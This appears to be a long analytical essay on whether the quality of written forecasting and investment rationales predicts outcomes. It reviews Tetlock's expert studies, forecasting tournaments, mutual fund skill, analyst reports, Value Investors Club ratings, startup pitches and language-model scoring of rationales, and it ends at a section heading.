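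Tetlock also classified people rather than individual memos, so the finding doesn't supply a likelihood ratio for a well-written rationale, though it suggests that the ratio depends on what the reader rewards. An evaluator who gives high marks for a single clear thesis will tend to favor hedgehogs, while one who gives them for treating the other side fairly will tend to favor foxes. Open-mindedness made foxes less accurate in one of Tetlock's exercises, in which experts worked through alternative scenarios before forecasting. The foxes gave too much credit to unlikely possibilities, while the hedgehogs dismissed the scenarios and their scores did not change.

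### Decisions in conflicts

A smaller study tested forecasts of the decisions that parties make in a particular dispute. Green and Armstrong (2007), in *The Ombudsman*, collected 106 forecasts by experts and 169 by novices about eight real conflicts, including a disguised version of a 1970s border dispute between Iraq and Syria and a dispute between football players and management. *Don’t Trust Experts’ Forecasts, O.R. Study Says*, a summary from the journal's publisher, INFORMS, reports that experts were right 32% of the time and undergraduates 29%, while guessing would have been right 28% of the time. An earlier version, Green's *Value of expertise for forecasting decisions in conflicts*, adds that the more experienced experts were no more accurate than the others.

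With 106 forecasts, the margin of error on the experts' 32% is about nine points either way, and larger in practice because many of the forecasts concern the same conflicts. The study therefore rules out a large advantage for experts, at least in conflicts like these eight, but not a modest one.

The decisions were partly predictable. In *Role Thinking* (Green and Armstrong, 2011), groups of novices played the parties in nine conflicts and negotiated with one another. Their decisions matched the real ones 60% of the time. Experts apparently find it hard to work out alone how several parties will react to each other.

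### What the tournaments achieved

Tetlock's experts had little reason to try hard, since nobody would ever learn who had won. From 2011 to 2015 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), a research agency of the US intelligence community, ran tournaments that rewarded accuracy. Tetlock's Good Judgment Project beat four other research programs at estimating probabilities for questions on topics such as oil prices, clashes in the East China Sea, and changes of leader in Russia and Zimbabwe.

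Tetlock and colleagues report that their best method of combining forecasts was on the right side of 50% in 86.2% of daily forecasts. Some of those forecasts came shortly before the answer was known, and if most questions ended with no change, always predicting no change would also have been right most of the time. Comparisons on the same questions are therefore better evidence of skill. The method outperformed the simple average of forecasts from untrained volunteers working alone by 60%, and the other programs by 40%.

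The project randomly assigned forecasters to different conditions, so researchers could estimate where much of the gain in accuracy came from. Training in how to avoid common biases improved accuracy by about 10%. Working in teams or trading in prediction markets added roughly another 10%, and recruiting and keeping better forecasters accounted for about 10% of the advantage over the other programs. The largest single improvement, 35% over a plain average, came from better statistical methods of combining the numerical forecasts, which don't require anyone to read the forecasters' reasoning.

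Each year the project also moved its top 2% of forecasters, the "superforecasters", into elite teams. Their scores did not fall back toward the average the next year, as they should have if the forecasters had merely been lucky. Some of the experts the project consulted had predicted such a fall. In the second year, five teams of twelve superforecasters beat the accuracy goals that IARPA had set for the fourth. Luck can't explain this, but individual talent may not explain all of it, because the superforecasters now also had excellent teammates and a flattering title. Tetlock's group acknowledge that they don't know how well the same people would have done without the title.

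The tournaments' time horizons were short. Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues report in *Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales* that questions stayed open for between several weeks and more than a year. Most of the questions in Tetlock's book looked one, three or five years ahead. The tournaments are therefore strong evidence of skill at forecasting months ahead, but weak evidence about longer ranges.

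### Were the questions too hard?

The economist Bryan Caplan, writing on Econlib (2005), argued that Tetlock's choice of questions made experts look worse than they are. One of the book's rules was that questions should not strike experts as dumb. According to Caplan, this excluded questions on which a field has reached a solid consensus, so the book shows that experts are overconfident about controversial matters but is not evidence against their core findings. In a second Econlib post (2007), he described the questions as too hard for experts and too easy for chimps. A reader of the 2005 post compared the questions to betting on football against the point spread, the handicap that bookmakers set to make a game roughly even. A bettor may know which team will win and still do no better than chance against the spread.

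The objection seems right as a defense of expertise in general. Undergraduates who answered some of the book's questions did much worse than the experts, so knowledge clearly helped. But the objection doesn't explain why simple projections of recent trends were more accurate than the experts on the same hard questions. It also offers little reassurance to someone evaluating a memo. Nobody commissions four pages on a question whose answer every specialist already knows, so memo questions are selected for difficulty in much the same way.

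*Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) scored predictions that specialists and generalists had made in 1988 and 1997 about the following 5, 10 and 25 years. The predictions covered which countries would openly become nuclear powers and where borders would change. Tetlock and his colleagues chose these topics because such changes are rare but have known warning signs.

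On nuclear weapons, specialists had an average Brier score of 0.034 and generalists 0.057. Relative to a baseline of always forecasting the overall frequency of such changes, their skill scores are about 0.56 and 0.25. On borders, specialists scored 0.097 and generalists 0.092, for skill scores of about 0.24 and 0.28. Both groups therefore beat the baseline on borders, but specializing did not help.

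The sample included only 15 nuclear specialists across the two years. Only three countries on the nuclear list changed status by 2022: India and Pakistan in 1998 and North Korea in 2006. A different decision by one government could have changed the specialists' lead considerably. Still, the results contradict the strong claim that nobody can forecast politics beyond a few years. Tetlock and colleagues also deny that the 2005 book showed experts to be no better than chimps, and say reviewers often exaggerated how poorly experts had done.

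### Forecasts of AI progress

In October 2026, the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of predictions about AI in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Todd found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less, while the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic.

Some forecasts were far off. Todd, who was more bullish than most, predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It reached 94% by September. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a mathematical problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of those problems, was made with Claude and appeared in November 2026.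 Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annualized revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and they passed that figure by July.

These failures are related. By Todd's own account, much of the error in Todd's early forecasts came from uncertainty about whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would continue or return to the older trend. Many of those forecasts assumed a rate between the two, but the faster trend continued. Anyone who made the same guess would have forecast too low on mathematics, programming and revenue.

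Statisticians have a formula for this. If n forecasts have errors with an average correlation of ρ, they carry about as much information about a forecaster's typical error as this many independent ones:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Ten forecasts with a correlation of 0.8 (an invented figure) are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasts. An evaluator may therefore learn little more about a forecaster from ten misses on AI progress than from one. Likewise, someone who bet on the faster trend would look brilliant on all ten questions after being right about one thing.

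Some forecasters expected AI to advance faster than it did. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked their own scenario of very rapid progress, *AI 2027*, and found that AI had advanced at about 65% of the predicted pace on measurable quantities. They later revised that figure to about 75%. Todd still counts the scenario among the most accurate forecasts. It was also a long, vivid story with a single big idea, so a hedgehog's style does not guarantee a bad forecast.

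### Which political questions are near chance

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein came from opposing traditions, one known for studying experts' errors and the other for studying their skill, but they agreed on when to trust an expert's intuition. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they wrote that the environment must be regular enough to be predictable and the expert must have had a chance to learn its regularities. These conditions also apply to a written forecast, since even a careful writer relies on intuition to decide how much each consideration should count.

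Short-range weather forecasting meets both conditions, because the atmosphere follows stable laws over a few days and forecasters learn every day whether they were right. Gardner and Tetlock rank these forecasters, along with bridge players, among the best-calibrated professionals. AI progress over the past two years also met both conditions fairly well, because benchmark scores followed a steady trend and new results arrived every few months. Todd noticed the forecasting errors by the end of 2025 and made more accurate forecasts afterwards.

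Revolutions are among the hardest political events to predict. An Egyptian deciding whether to join a protest in 2011 had to guess how many others would come and whether soldiers would shoot. Everyone else was guessing too, so a small change in what people expected could change the outcome. Revolutions are also too rare for analysts to get much practice predicting them. Analysts had often said that conditions for unrest existed in Tunisia and Egypt, but those conditions had existed for decades, and the essay in Cato Unbound found no forecaster who had predicted the upheavals of 2011.

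Most political questions lie somewhere in between. Building a nuclear weapon takes years of visible work, which gives specialists something regular to study. Borders also change slowly, but the changes often depend on the course of a war or the collapse of a government, and knowing the history of a dispute may not help much in predicting those. A single negotiation has fewer regularities that an outsider can observe, and an expert who misjudges one seldom gets a score. On questions about the next few months, the tournaments supplied the feedback that ordinary political work lacks, which is probably one reason their best forecasters did so much better than the experts in Tetlock's book.

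On this evidence, unaided experts are near chance at predicting what the parties to a particular dispute will decide or when an upheaval will begin. They are also near chance on contested questions several years ahead, unless the subject changes slowly and gives early warning. Combined forecasts from people with good track records are well above chance on many questions about the next few months.

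A ceasefire by the end of March has features of both groups. The horizon is short and past talks provide base rates, but the outcome depends on what two governments decide. A market price of 40 cents may already reflect most of the skill found in the tournaments, since Tetlock and colleagues found that prediction markets improved accuracy about as much as teams did.

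## Investment arguments and market returns

Stock-picking has better records than most near-chance domains, because shares have daily prices and anyone can compare a recommendation with what the share did next. There is also a theory of why good arguments should not help. As Cochrane and Moskowitz explain in *Luck versus Skill*, the economist Eugene Fama reasoned in 1970 that if prices already reflect public information, fund managers can't earn abnormal returns by using it. An abnormal return, or alpha, is the part of a return that an investor could not have earned by taking the same risks passively. Borrowing money to buy more of an index fund, for instance, raises the expected return but takes no skill.

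### What the price already contains

If public documents show that a $90 share is worth $100, investors who have read them will compete to buy it until the price is close to $100. The argument remains true, but later readers have nothing to gain from it.

Suppose a drug company's shares will be worth $100 if regulators approve its new drug and $20 if they don't. An analyst writes a memo that reviews the trials, cites them correctly and concludes that approval has an 80% chance. The shares already trade at $84, which is 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 20. If the analyst is exactly right, a buyer has an 80% chance of gaining $16 and a 20% chance of losing $64, for an average profit of zero. The memo is then worthless as a guide to returns, however carefully it documents the 80%. If the true chance is 85%, the shares are worth $88 and the buyer can expect to gain about 4.8%, entirely because the market's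 estimate is five percentage points too low.

Readers can therefore judge an investment argument by what it adds to the information already in the price. This is harder for a share than for the ceasefire contract, because a share price combines expectations about profits, interest rates and risk over many years, and the reader has to work out what those expectations are. Memos often skip this step, explaining that a company is growing quickly under good managers but giving no reason to think that other investors have missed either fact.

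*Do Fund Managers Identify and Share Profitable Ideas?*, by Gray and Kern, summarizes Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz's 1980 argument that prices can't reflect everything. If prices were always right, investors who paid for research would earn nothing from it. They would stop doing it, and prices would become less accurate. Some mispricing therefore has to remain, enough to cover the cost of finding it.

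How much mispricing remains should depend on the company. If researching a company costs $1 million, a fund that can invest $1 billion in its shares recovers the cost from a mispricing of 0.1%, while a fund that can invest only $10 million needs a mispricing of 10%. Larger mispricings can therefore persist in small companies whose shares rarely trade. Gray and Kern count as private any information that comes from collecting and processing public documents well, so a memo based entirely on public filings can be valuable if few other people have done the work.

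### The record of fund managers

If research earns a return, professional fund managers should be earning it. Fama and French (2010), in *Luck versus Skill in the Cross-Section of Mutual Fund Returns*, start from the fact that all investors together own the whole market. If passive investors earn the market's return before costs, active investors as a group must earn it too, so some can beat the market only if others trail it. After costs, active investors as a group must trail the market.

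The data cover US stock funds from 1984 to 2006, an average of about 1,300 at a time. The money invested in them earned 0.8 to 1.1 percentage points a year less than comparable passive portfolios, depending on the model of risk. Almost all of this shortfall came from the funds' expenses, so managers as a group roughly matched the market before expenses.

To test whether some funds might still be skilled, Fama and French simulated 10,000 histories in which every fund had exactly enough skill to cover its costs, and compared the spread of simulated results with the real one. Funds near the 90th percentile had beaten their benchmarks by more than 3.3% a year for as long as they were in the sample, but about 90% of the simulations produced a better result at that percentile. Most of these funds were probably lucky, and their true alpha after costs was negative. The real funds did about as well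 as the simulated ones only around the top 3%, and even there it was impossible to tell the skilled managers from the lucky ones.

Before expenses, there was some real skill, good and bad. Fama and French estimate that true alpha varied across funds with a standard deviation of about 1.25 percentage points a year. The typical error in measuring one fund's alpha was much larger, about 3.4 points. If both are roughly normal, the share of a fund's measured advantage that an investor should expect to be real is:

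1.25² / (1.25² + 3.4²) ≈ 0.12

If a fund has beaten its benchmark by 5 percentage points a year before expenses, we should therefore expect its true advantage to be about 0.6 points, which its fees could easily use up.

Later work suggests that this test was too strict. Harvey and Liu (2022), in *Luck versus Skill in the Cross Section of Mutual Fund Returns*, show that it included funds with very short records, which produce extreme results in the simulations and make real skill harder to detect. An earlier study by Kosowski and colleagues (2006) found skill too easily. With corrected methods, Harvey and Liu's evidence for skill falls between the results of the two earlier tests. Barras, Scaillet and Wermers (2010), in *False Discoveries in Mutual Fund Performance*, separated luck from skill in another way and found that 75% of funds had an alpha of zero after expenses. They also found that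 the proportion of skilled funds was significant before 1996 but had almost vanished by 2006.

*SPIVA U.S. Mid-Year 2026* (Ganti, Flaherty and Didio, 2026) reports that 67% of active funds investing in large US companies did worse than the S&P 500 index in the first half of 2026, compared with 79% in 2025. Conditions were favorable, since smaller companies did much better than the index and a manager could beat it just by holding a few of them. Of the funds investing in mid-sized US companies, 74% trailed their own benchmarks, as did 69% of those investing in small ones. Only 38% of emerging-market funds trailed theirs, though six months is a short test.

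Fees explain only part of why active managers trail the market. According to S&P Dow Jones Indices' *SPIVA Institutional Scorecard Year-End 2025*, 67% of institutional accounts invested in large US companies trailed the S&P 500 in 2025 even before fees. Over longer periods, the results are worse in some categories. InvestmentNews' *Active funds gained ground in 2026, but 75% still trail passive* (2026) reports that 5% of active funds in large growth companies survived the past ten years and beat their passive rivals. The figure was 25.5% for funds in large value companies, whose share prices are low relative to measures such as profits.

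Success also rarely lasts. Of the US stock funds in the top quarter in 2021, 0.46% stayed there through 2025, according to ETF Trends. This is close to the (1/4)⁴, or 0.39%, expected if rankings were pure luck. But it is weak evidence against skill. As Fama and French point out, a ranking based on a short period is mostly noise, so even a skilled fund would probably drop out of the top quarter at some point in four years.

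These records give a base rate for investment arguments, since most active funds employ people to write and defend them. But a fund's return averages over many holdings, and the manager may have a strong case for only a few. *Best Ideas* (2011), by Randolph Cohen, Christopher Polk and Bernhard Silli, describes managers who argue for one holding with great conviction but whose portfolios contain, say, 150. When pressed on how they can know so much about so many companies, some admit that they have a few core ideas and many other stocks that "round out" the portfolio. Because their conviction does not extend to those other stocks, the fund's overall return is a poor test of the argument for that one holding.

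### Analysts' reports

Analysts at investment banks publish their arguments about individual companies, so researchers can study the text. In *Information Content of Equity Analyst Reports*, Asquith, Mikhail and Au (2003) hand-coded 1,126 reports from 1997 to 1999 by 56 highly ranked analysts. Their measures included how strongly the written arguments supported the analyst's opinion.

The stronger an analyst's arguments, the more the share price moved when the report came out. When an analyst repeated an earlier recommendation, only the arguments and changes in the target price had a significant effect. The arguments also mattered when the company had released news at the same time, which suggests that analysts helped investors interpret it. Investors responded to the reasoning, but the price movement alone doesn't show that the reasoning was right, and it leaves less to gain for anyone who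 reads the report later.

In the study, share prices reached the analysts' twelve-month targets in 54% of cases, even under a generous test that counted a target as met if the price touched it on any day of the year. More optimistic targets were less likely to be reached. Accuracy had no correlation with the analysts' method of valuing the company, whether they used a simple multiple of earnings or the detailed cash-flow models that textbooks prefer.

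Language models have since made it possible to study far more reports. Lv (2024), in *The Value of Information from Sell-side Analysts*, used a language model to convert the text of reports into numbers, and found that these numbers explained more than 10% of the variation in share returns around publication. Over half of this came from passages analyzing the company's income statement.

Lv (2025), in *Do Sell-side Analyst Reports Have Investment Value?*, tested whether the text of analyst reports predicts stock returns over the following twelve months, using about 1.2 million reports on US companies from 2000 to 2023. For each period, Lv trained a statistical model on earlier reports to find which features of the text had preceded high returns, then used it to rank new reports. Buying the stocks with the highest predicted returns and betting against those with the lowest earned an average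 of 1.04% a month. After adjustment for common sources of return, a statistically significant 0.68% a month remained.

Most of the passages that predicted later returns had not moved prices immediately. Discussion of company strategy and long-term prospects made up 15% of the text but contributed 41% of the trading strategy's return relative to its risk. Financial analysis, the largest category, contributed about 16%, which Lv attributes to the market absorbing standard financial data quickly. Much of the profit came from reports in which an analyst downgraded a stock after bad news but still described it favorably, in one example as "an attractive long-term investment". Investors apparently reacted to the downgrade and neglected the rest of the report.

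The language model's training data may have included what happened to these companies. Lv tested four models on reports published after their training data ended, and the strategy earned even more, between 1.76% and 5.28% a month. The test covered less than a year for the newest model, so the exact figures mean little, but they are evidence that memorization doesn't explain the whole result.

Lv's work is good evidence that public arguments can contain information the price lacks, but it is not evidence that better arguments predict better returns, because the statistical model was built to find any feature of the text that had preceded high returns, not to grade the reasoning. *Multi-Agent Debate for Explainable Trading* (2026) did grade reasoning, in simulated trading by language models, and found that higher scores rarely came with higher returns.

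### Write-ups that professionals rated

The closest thing to a direct test with human investors comes from the Value Investors Club, a private website that hedge fund managers Joel Greenblatt and John Petry founded in 2000. The club is limited to 250 members, most of them hedge fund managers. It accepts about 6% of applicants and judges them only on a write-up of one investment idea, usually 1,000 to 2,000 words long. Members post under pseudonyms, so they have little reason to write for reputation. Each must submit two to six ideas a year.

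Members also rate one another's ideas from 1 to 10. The club tells them to judge only the quality of the investment thesis, and it closes the rating after two weeks to keep them from waiting to see how the stock does. A rating counts if at least five members have voted. Gray and Kern collected all 3,273 write-ups from 2000 through 2008, including embarrassing ones, because the site does not delete them. Their main analysis covers roughly 1,950 recommendations to buy US shares and 242 to sell.

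As a group, the shares that members recommended buying returned 17.3% over one year, against 10.1% for companies of similar size and price relative to book value. After three years the gap was 18 percentage points. The study's headline figure is an abnormal return of 1.38% a month for shares held for one month. With a one-year holding period, the same method gives 0.25% a month, which is not statistically significant, though weighting every calendar month equally gives a significant 0.68%. The evidence on sell recommendations was inconclusive.

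The gains were largest in small and rarely traded companies, as Grossman and Stiglitz's argument would suggest. CFA Institute's *Do Good Investment Managers Give Away Great Ideas?* (2012) describes an updated version of the study, written with Steven Crawford, that extends the data to 2011. It puts the abnormal return at 6% to 24% a year, depending on the method and period, but finds almost none for companies worth more than $2 billion. The journal version, *Why Do Fund Managers Identify and Share Profitable Ideas?* (2017), still reports abnormal returns on the members' recommendations. It concludes that members share ideas to get feedback and to draw other investors' money into the same stocks.

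The lowest-rated idea in the club's history was a recommendation to buy shares in the investment bank Lehman Brothers, posted on September 14, 2008. The community gave it 1.3, more than five standard deviations below the average. The next day another member pointed out that Lehman had filed for bankruptcy. "I didn't know Lehman was already bankrupted when I posted this," the writer answered, and agreed that the report deserved its rating. Shareholders are last in line when a company goes bankrupt, so this one fact, which readers could find in the news, was enough to reject the recommendation, however good the analysis of the bank's businesses.

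In their first test, Gray and Kern found what they call weak evidence that ratings predicted returns across ordinary write-ups. They ran a regression of abnormal returns on ratings for each month and averaged the results. They left out the first month's return, in case an early price rise had influenced the votes. When they compared each stock with a portfolio of similar ones, an extra rating point went with a return about 4 to 5 percentage points higher from the second month to the sixth, which was barely significant. The effect was smaller over the next six months, and it was not significant in either period when they compared each stock with a single similar company.

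The result gives a rough estimate of validity, the correlation between rating and return. A rating of 1.3 was over five standard deviations below the average of about 5.1, so one standard deviation of the ratings is less than 0.8 points, which corresponds to a difference in return of at most about 4 percentage points. If five-month returns on such stocks have a standard deviation of 40 percentage points (an assumed figure), the correlation is at most about 0.1. That is low, but it could be valuable to an investor who makes many such bets.

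Gray and Kern then divided the buy recommendations into five groups by rating and calculated each group's abnormal return per month over a one-year holding period:

| Rating | Every month counts equally | Months with more stocks count more |
|---|---|---|
| Highest fifth | 3.42% | 1.23% |
| Second | 0.89% | 0.92% |
| Third | 0.33% | −0.03% |
| Fourth | 0.29% | 0.23% |
| Lowest fifth | 0.49% | 0.88% |

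In the first column, the highest-rated ideas have by far the best returns, and the groups below the second are in no clear order. The gap between the highest and lowest groups is 2.9 points a month in that column but 0.35 in the other, which is well within the margin of error. Over two years, the lowest group does slightly better than the highest. Much of the gap in the first column must therefore come from months when the portfolios held few stocks, and a few lucky picks can dominate the returns in such months.

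A third comparison also supports the ratings. Over one year, the highest-rated fifth beat similar companies by 21.7%, while the lowest-rated fifth almost exactly matched them. A difference this large is unlikely to be chance, but a few enormous winners can skew such averages, and shares bought in the same period tend to rise and fall together. Gray and Kern excluded early price movements from their regressions but don't mention doing so here. They conclude that there is strong evidence that members can tell good ideas from bad. The evidence seems moderate, given how much the gap depends on the method, and most of the ability seems to lie in recognizing the best ideas.

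One would expect a different pattern if errors were more informative than polish, though the club may have weakened that pattern by not admitting most poor writers. The lowest-rated ideas also did about as well as similar companies, not worse, which makes sense if a flaw in an argument usually just removes the reason to think the stock is mispriced. For example, in October 2009 a member recommended buying Seahawk Drilling, and another replied with more than 3,000 words of objections. After reading both, a third member decided that the stock was not worth buying at any price, but not worth betting against either.

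Even a strong correlation would not have shown that argument quality alone predicts returns. The raters were professional investors who may have already known the companies, and Gray and Kern treat a rating as a measure of how well members expect the stock to do. The ratings may also have helped cause the returns. CFA Institute notes that trading in recommended shares rose in the month after a posting, and highly rated ideas may have attracted the most buyers.

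Anyone using ratings of this type, whether they come from people or language models, also needs to test them against outcomes. *ValueBlindBench* (2026) checks whether AI judges of investment rationales agree with one another, but it explicitly does not treat agreement as evidence of investment skill.

### Startup pitches

Young private companies have no market price that could already reflect a good argument, so investors have to rely more on their own judgment of the case. In *Persuading Investors*, Hu and Ma (2025) studied how founders' delivery affects that judgment. They collected more than 1,000 videos, mostly one to three minutes long, that founders recorded between 2010 and 2019 when applying to five American accelerators, which invest small fixed sums in new companies. They used software to measure facial expressions, tone of voice and choice of words, then combined the results into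 a single score for how positive, warm and enthusiastic a pitch was.

A pitch one standard deviation more positive was about three percentage points more likely to be funded, a 35% increase over the average rate. The result held when Hu and Ma controlled for the founders' education, employment and previous startups. But funded companies with more positive pitches did no better afterwards, and did worse by many measures, which included number of employees, whether the company's website was still running, and later fundraising.

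This is better evidence about delivery than about argument, because the score leaves out the market analysis, the financial projections and whether the business plan makes sense. The closest equivalent in a written memo would be a confident, upbeat tone. The study gives investors a reason to be wary of that tone, but it doesn't show that they should ignore a well-reasoned plan.

The poor results of the funded companies are also less damning than they look, because investors chose which companies to fund. Suppose 400 startups apply, 100 of each type below, with these (invented) chances of success:

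| | Enthusiastic pitch | Flat pitch |
|---|---|---|
| Strong plan | 45% | 40% |
| Weak plan | 15% | 8% |

Among all applicants, 30% of startups with enthusiastic pitches succeed, compared with 24% of those with flat pitches. Suppose investors fund every startup with at least a 10% chance of success, which excludes only those with both a weak plan and a flat pitch. Among funded startups, 30% of those with enthusiastic pitches succeed, compared with 40% of those with flat pitches. Enthusiasm now looks harmful because the only funded startups with flat pitches had strong plans, even though enthusiasm helped in every row of the table.

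Hu and Ma's preferred explanation is that investors lower the bar for enthusiastic founders, not that enthusiasm causes failure. In the example, investors lower it by the right amount, but Hu and Ma believe that real investors lower it too far. They support this with an experiment in which MBA students watched ten pitches, chose investments and estimated each startup's chance of success. The students thought startups with more positive pitches were more likely to succeed, and Hu and Ma attribute 82% of the effect of delivery on the students' choices to such beliefs and 18% to taste. They call the beliefs inaccurate because those startups had done no better in reality, but that comparison again covers only companies that received funding. A firmer answer would require following the startups that the accelerators turned down.

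## Studies that compare written rationales with outcomes

The evaluator with the ceasefire memo would ideally have thousands of earlier memos, a rating of each one and a record of what happened. Researchers have assembled collections like this for short rationales by human forecasters. The largest contains 55,463 rationales, mostly about politics, economics and security. It provides a direct estimate of validity, the correlation between quality and accuracy.

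### Wording and skill

The first studies looked at vocabulary. *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text* (Zong, Ritter and Hovy, 2020) used 55,099 forecasts that 2,284 people had explained in writing on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site. It ranked people by Brier score, adjusted for question difficulty, and compared the writing of the top 500 with that of the bottom 500. The top group's explanations were almost 50% longer, with more numbers, more quotations from outside sources and less emotional language. They referred more to the past and less to the present and future, and used more tentative words, such as "maybe" and "perhaps".

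A computer program could use these differences to tell strong forecasters from weak ones. Given everything a person had written, the best program distinguished members of the top 200 from members of the bottom 200 about 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It was right 65% of the time for the top and bottom 1,000, which include many people of middling skill.

Zong and colleagues then compared each person's better forecasts with the same person's worse ones, which is closer to the evaluator's task. They used 16,044 research notes in which 19 financial analysts predicted companies' earnings per share. In these notes, uncertain wording went with lower accuracy. Zong and colleagues suggest that skilled forecasters express more uncertainty in general, but that any given person is more likely to be right when they feel sure. This explanation is tentative, because the two results come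 from different fields and 19 analysts are too few to check it properly.

Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues (2022), in *What do forecasting rationales reveal about thinking patterns of top geopolitical forecasters?*, looked for two habits of reasoning. The first was the use of comparison classes, groups of similar past cases that can supply a base rate. When asked whether North Korea would launch a medium-range or longer missile in the summer of 2019, one forecaster described how Kim Jong Un behaves when he feels ignored. Another used a comparison class, noting that the last known launch of that type was in 2017, which at least gives a rough idea of how often such launches happen. The second habit was dialectical complexity, weighing considerations that point in different directions and reaching a conclusion that takes them all into account. A similar habit separated Tetlock's foxes, with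 their "howevers", from his hedgehogs.

Forecasters' use of comparison classes and the dialectical complexity of their rationales both correlated with accuracy in two tournaments. Among 485 paid online workers in a 2019 tournament, the correlations were 0.18 for comparison classes and 0.20 for dialectical complexity. In the Good Judgment Project's tournament, they were 0.32 and 0.28. Tentative wording correlated with accuracy less consistently, at 0.17 in the first tournament and 0.03 in the second, which is indistinguishable from zero.

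In the project's last year, forecasters could also tick a box to say they had used a comparison class. Karvetski and colleagues found that ticking the box correlated with accuracy at only 0.15 that year, compared with 0.33 for comparison classes that a program found in the text. A memo that includes its base rate therefore deserves more credit than one whose author merely says they considered base rates.

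All of these correlations for political forecasts are calculated across people, averaging at least ten rationales for each person. They help in deciding whose forecasts to read, but are less useful to the evaluator, who has only one memo to judge.

### Scoring sixty patterns of reasoning

In June 2026, Karvetski and a partly different group of colleagues published a study that measured both forecasters and single forecasts. It used the Good Judgment Project's tournament again, so it is not independent of the 2022 results. The team had a language model read each rationale, whereas the earlier work had counted words.

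The study used the first rationale that each forecaster wrote on each yes-or-no question, if it had at least ten words. This left 55,463 rationales on 368 questions. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored each one for sixty patterns, at a total cost of about $400. A score of 0 meant the pattern was absent, 1 meant it was partly present, and 2 meant it was clearly present. The patterns included statistical reasoning, attention to the time left before the deadline, confirmation bias, extreme confidence, and whether the forecast matched the rationale.

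The researchers used a regression to combine the scores into a single composite. They fitted it on four-fifths of the questions and applied it to the remaining fifth, repeating this for each fifth so that no rationale's composite used the outcome of its own question. They preregistered the main analysis and their predictions of whether each pattern would be associated with better or worse accuracy.

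They measured accuracy against the crowd, meaning the median of the previous eleven forecasts. If c is the crowd's probability, p the forecaster's and o the outcome (0 or 1), then:

accuracy = (c − o)² − (p − o)²

A positive figure means the forecaster had a better Brier score than the crowd. Of the forecasts, 43% beat the crowd, 48% did worse, and the rest tied.

The composite had a correlation of 0.19 with the accuracy of single forecasts and 0.51 with the accuracy of forecasters, averaged over a season of at least ten rationales. The best combination of older text-analysis methods had correlations of 0.06 and 0.39, respectively. More than 90% of the statistically significant relations between patterns and accuracy were in the predicted direction. Rationales with bias or vagueness tended to accompany worse forecasts, while those with concrete facts or attention to timing tended to accompany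 better ones.

To see what these correlations mean, square them. The composite explains 3.6% of the variation in accuracy among single forecasts and 26% among forecasters. Or imagine drawing two forecasts at random and betting that the one with the higher composite will be more accurate. If both measures follow a bell curve, the bet wins with this probability, where r is the correlation:

1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

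For single forecasts the answer is about 56%, and for forecasters about 67%. A coin flip would win half of the time.

### Why averaging raises the correlation

The gap between 0.19 and 0.51 comes largely from luck. Suppose the crowd gives an event 20%, and a forecaster who knows the true chance says 10%. Nine times in ten the event does not happen, and she beats the crowd by 0.04 − 0.01 = 0.03. One time in ten it happens, and she loses by 0.81 − 0.64 = 0.17. Her average advantage is 0.01, but the standard deviation on single questions is 0.06, six times as much. Nobody can tell from her rationale which of the ten occasions will go wrong, so even a perfect judge of reasoning could achieve only a low correlation on single forecasts.

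Over 36 independent questions like this one, the noise in her average falls to 0.06/√36 = 0.01, the same size as her advantage. Averaging also helps when judging rationales, because ten rationales are better evidence of how someone reasons than one is.

A later analysis in the same study gave each forecaster a single score based on the average of their rationales in a season. That score correlated at 0.55 with the forecaster's accuracy over the season, but at only 0.11 with the accuracy of individual forecasts.

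Luck probably doesn't explain all of the difference. The season-long measure scored forecasters on every day that a question was open, so it rewarded updating, whereas the measure for single forecasts used only their first attempt. Careful writers may also be more likely to update their forecasts. For a single memo on a ceasefire, the relevant figure is closer to 0.19 than to 0.51.

### What human raters rewarded

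The composite came from software fitted to past outcomes, which most readers of memos don't have. But in the tournament's final season, forecasters also rated the usefulness of one another's rationales from 1 to 5. The raters knew the questions because they had already forecast them. They also had a checklist the project had refined over four seasons. It covered comparison classes, the search for information, statistical models, the institutions and people involved, and unlikely events that could upset expectations.

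The study covered 58,104 ratings of 5,190 rationales. A rationale's average rating correlated at 0.07 with the accuracy of its forecast. Ratings therefore explain about 0.5% of the variation in accuracy, and the better-rated of two forecasts would be the more accurate one about 52% of the time. The composite's correlation with accuracy was 0.23 on the same rationales.

The raters' average ratings correlated at 0.62 with a rationale's length (the square root of its word count) and at 0.64 with how factual it was. Length had almost no relation to accuracy in this sample, with a correlation of −0.03. Factual rationales did go with better forecasts, but raters gave facts more credit than they deserved once the other patterns were taken into account. Raters gave almost no weight to extreme confidence, which was the strongest sign of a bad forecast.

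Most of the features that readers liked were individually associated with accuracy, but readers misjudged how much weight to give each one. A reader could easily make the same mistake with the ceasefire memo, because it is four pages long and cites dated sources, which are features that raters rewarded.

Raters also disagreed with each other. Among pairs who had rated at least 100 of the same rationales, the average correlation between their ratings was 0.33. With the scale reduced to "high" and "low", two raters gave the same answer 68.6% of the time, only slightly more often than they would by chance.

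But disagreement is not the main reason for the 0.07, because averaging removes most of it. Each rationale had about eleven ratings. If single ratings have a correlation of 0.33 with one another, the reliability of an average of eleven is:

11 × 0.33 / (1 + 10 × 0.33) ≈ 0.84

On this estimate, even an unlimited number of raters would raise the correlation with accuracy only from 0.07 to about 0.08. The group's ratings were consistent but had little to do with whether the forecast was right. A single rater's correlation would be lower, at about 0.04, which happens to match that of the made-up evaluator whose "strong" rating raised the chance that a forecast was right from 52% to 53.7%.

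Human ratings were more useful for judging the forecasters themselves. Among 141 forecasters with at least ten rated rationales, the average rating had a correlation of 0.40 with accuracy over the season. The composite had a higher correlation, 0.50, but the sample is too small to be confident of the difference.

### A second dataset, where readers did better

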